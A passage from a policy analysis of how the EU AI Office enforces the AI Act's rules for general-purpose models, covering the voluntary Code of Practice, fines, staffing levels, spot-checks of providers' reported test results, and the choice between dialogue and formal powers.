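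Signing the Code can even make a provider's failures easier to prove. If a signatory takes three weeks to report a serious cybersecurity breach, the AI Office can point to the Code's five-day deadline, whereas the Act sets no fixed deadline. The Office would still have to show that the delay broke the Act, because the Commission can't fine a company just for missing a deadline in a voluntary code.

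When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. Article 101 does not specify whether they should lower or raise the fine. A lower fine would make sense for a signatory that kept its commitments and broke the Act on a point the Code does not cover, but there is no obvious reason for leniency towards a company that signed the Code and then ignored it.

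### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in a written answer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. The figures of over 40 and 36 may be different counts of the same unit.

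Either number is enough to read 30 sets of answers, but not to test many models in depth. Suppose one evaluation covers all four compulsory risks and needs five people for each risk, working for 20 business days. It would occupy 20 people, more than half of a 36-person unit, for a month. The same people would also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and question other providers. The July amendments added to the AI Office's work by putting it in charge of many AI systems built on their makers' own models.

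Outside help can fill part of the gap. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including tests for the four compulsory risks. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying the safety of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. He can improve the tests, but one adviser adds little capacity. Contractors add more, although they come from the same small group of specialists that providers need for their own outside evaluations.

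Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be roughly four times the size of the current safety unit. The Commission could also make better use of its current staff by testing a few models thoroughly and choosing them unpredictably, since providers would then have to prepare for the possibility of being tested.

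### Dialogue or the full range of powers

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA asked EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with every available power, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to the law firm WSGR.

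The letter's most useful demand is for the EU to verify what providers report, such as their computing use and their models' test scores. The strictest duties currently depend on companies' own declarations. Checking a test result can take much less work than a full evaluation. Suppose a provider reports that an attack works 1% of the time. If that figure were right, 50 repeat attempts would produce at least three successes only about 1% of the time, compared with 89% if the true rate were 10%.

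The Act makes random checks of this kind harder than they should be. To evaluate a model for compliance, the AI Office must show that the information it has is insufficient, and a provider could object that its report is complete. For models with systemic risk, the AI Office can instead use its power to investigate those risks, which seems broad enough to cover random checks.

Many companies and some governments have pressed for looser rules instead. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. France and Germany have also sought a higher compute threshold. They worry that a large American company can absorb the cost of lawyers and repeated requests, while a European start-up has to take engineers off its product. This is a good reason to send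 small providers shorter questionnaires and give them more time, but it does much less to justify leniency toward the few companies whose models can break into other people's systems.

The Commission defends dialogue by saying that it helps providers improve, and that the formal powers remain available if dialogue is not enough. Informal talks are also quicker than formal proceedings, and engineers may speak more openly when they are not preparing a legal defence. The AI Office has about 40 safety staff, too few to run formal cases against every provider.

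The OpenAI and Anthropic cases only partly support this approach. The AI Office moved to formal requests when the voluntary documents were inadequate, as it had promised. But the requests about the incidents became public more than two months after both companies had disclosed the break-ins and the Commission had gained its powers. After a serious incident, it would be better to send a formal request within days, while logs and memories are fresh, so that the duty to give complete answers applies from the start. The AI Office could continue its informal talks at the same time.

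If a provider agrees in a private dialogue to strengthen its monitoring, the public also can't tell whether it did. Christoph warns that providers will draw their own conclusions if the talks produce only vague assurances. Binding commitments under Article 93 would largely solve this problem for systemic risks if the Commission published them. The provider would avoid a long dispute, and the Commission could reopen the case if the provider broke its commitments.
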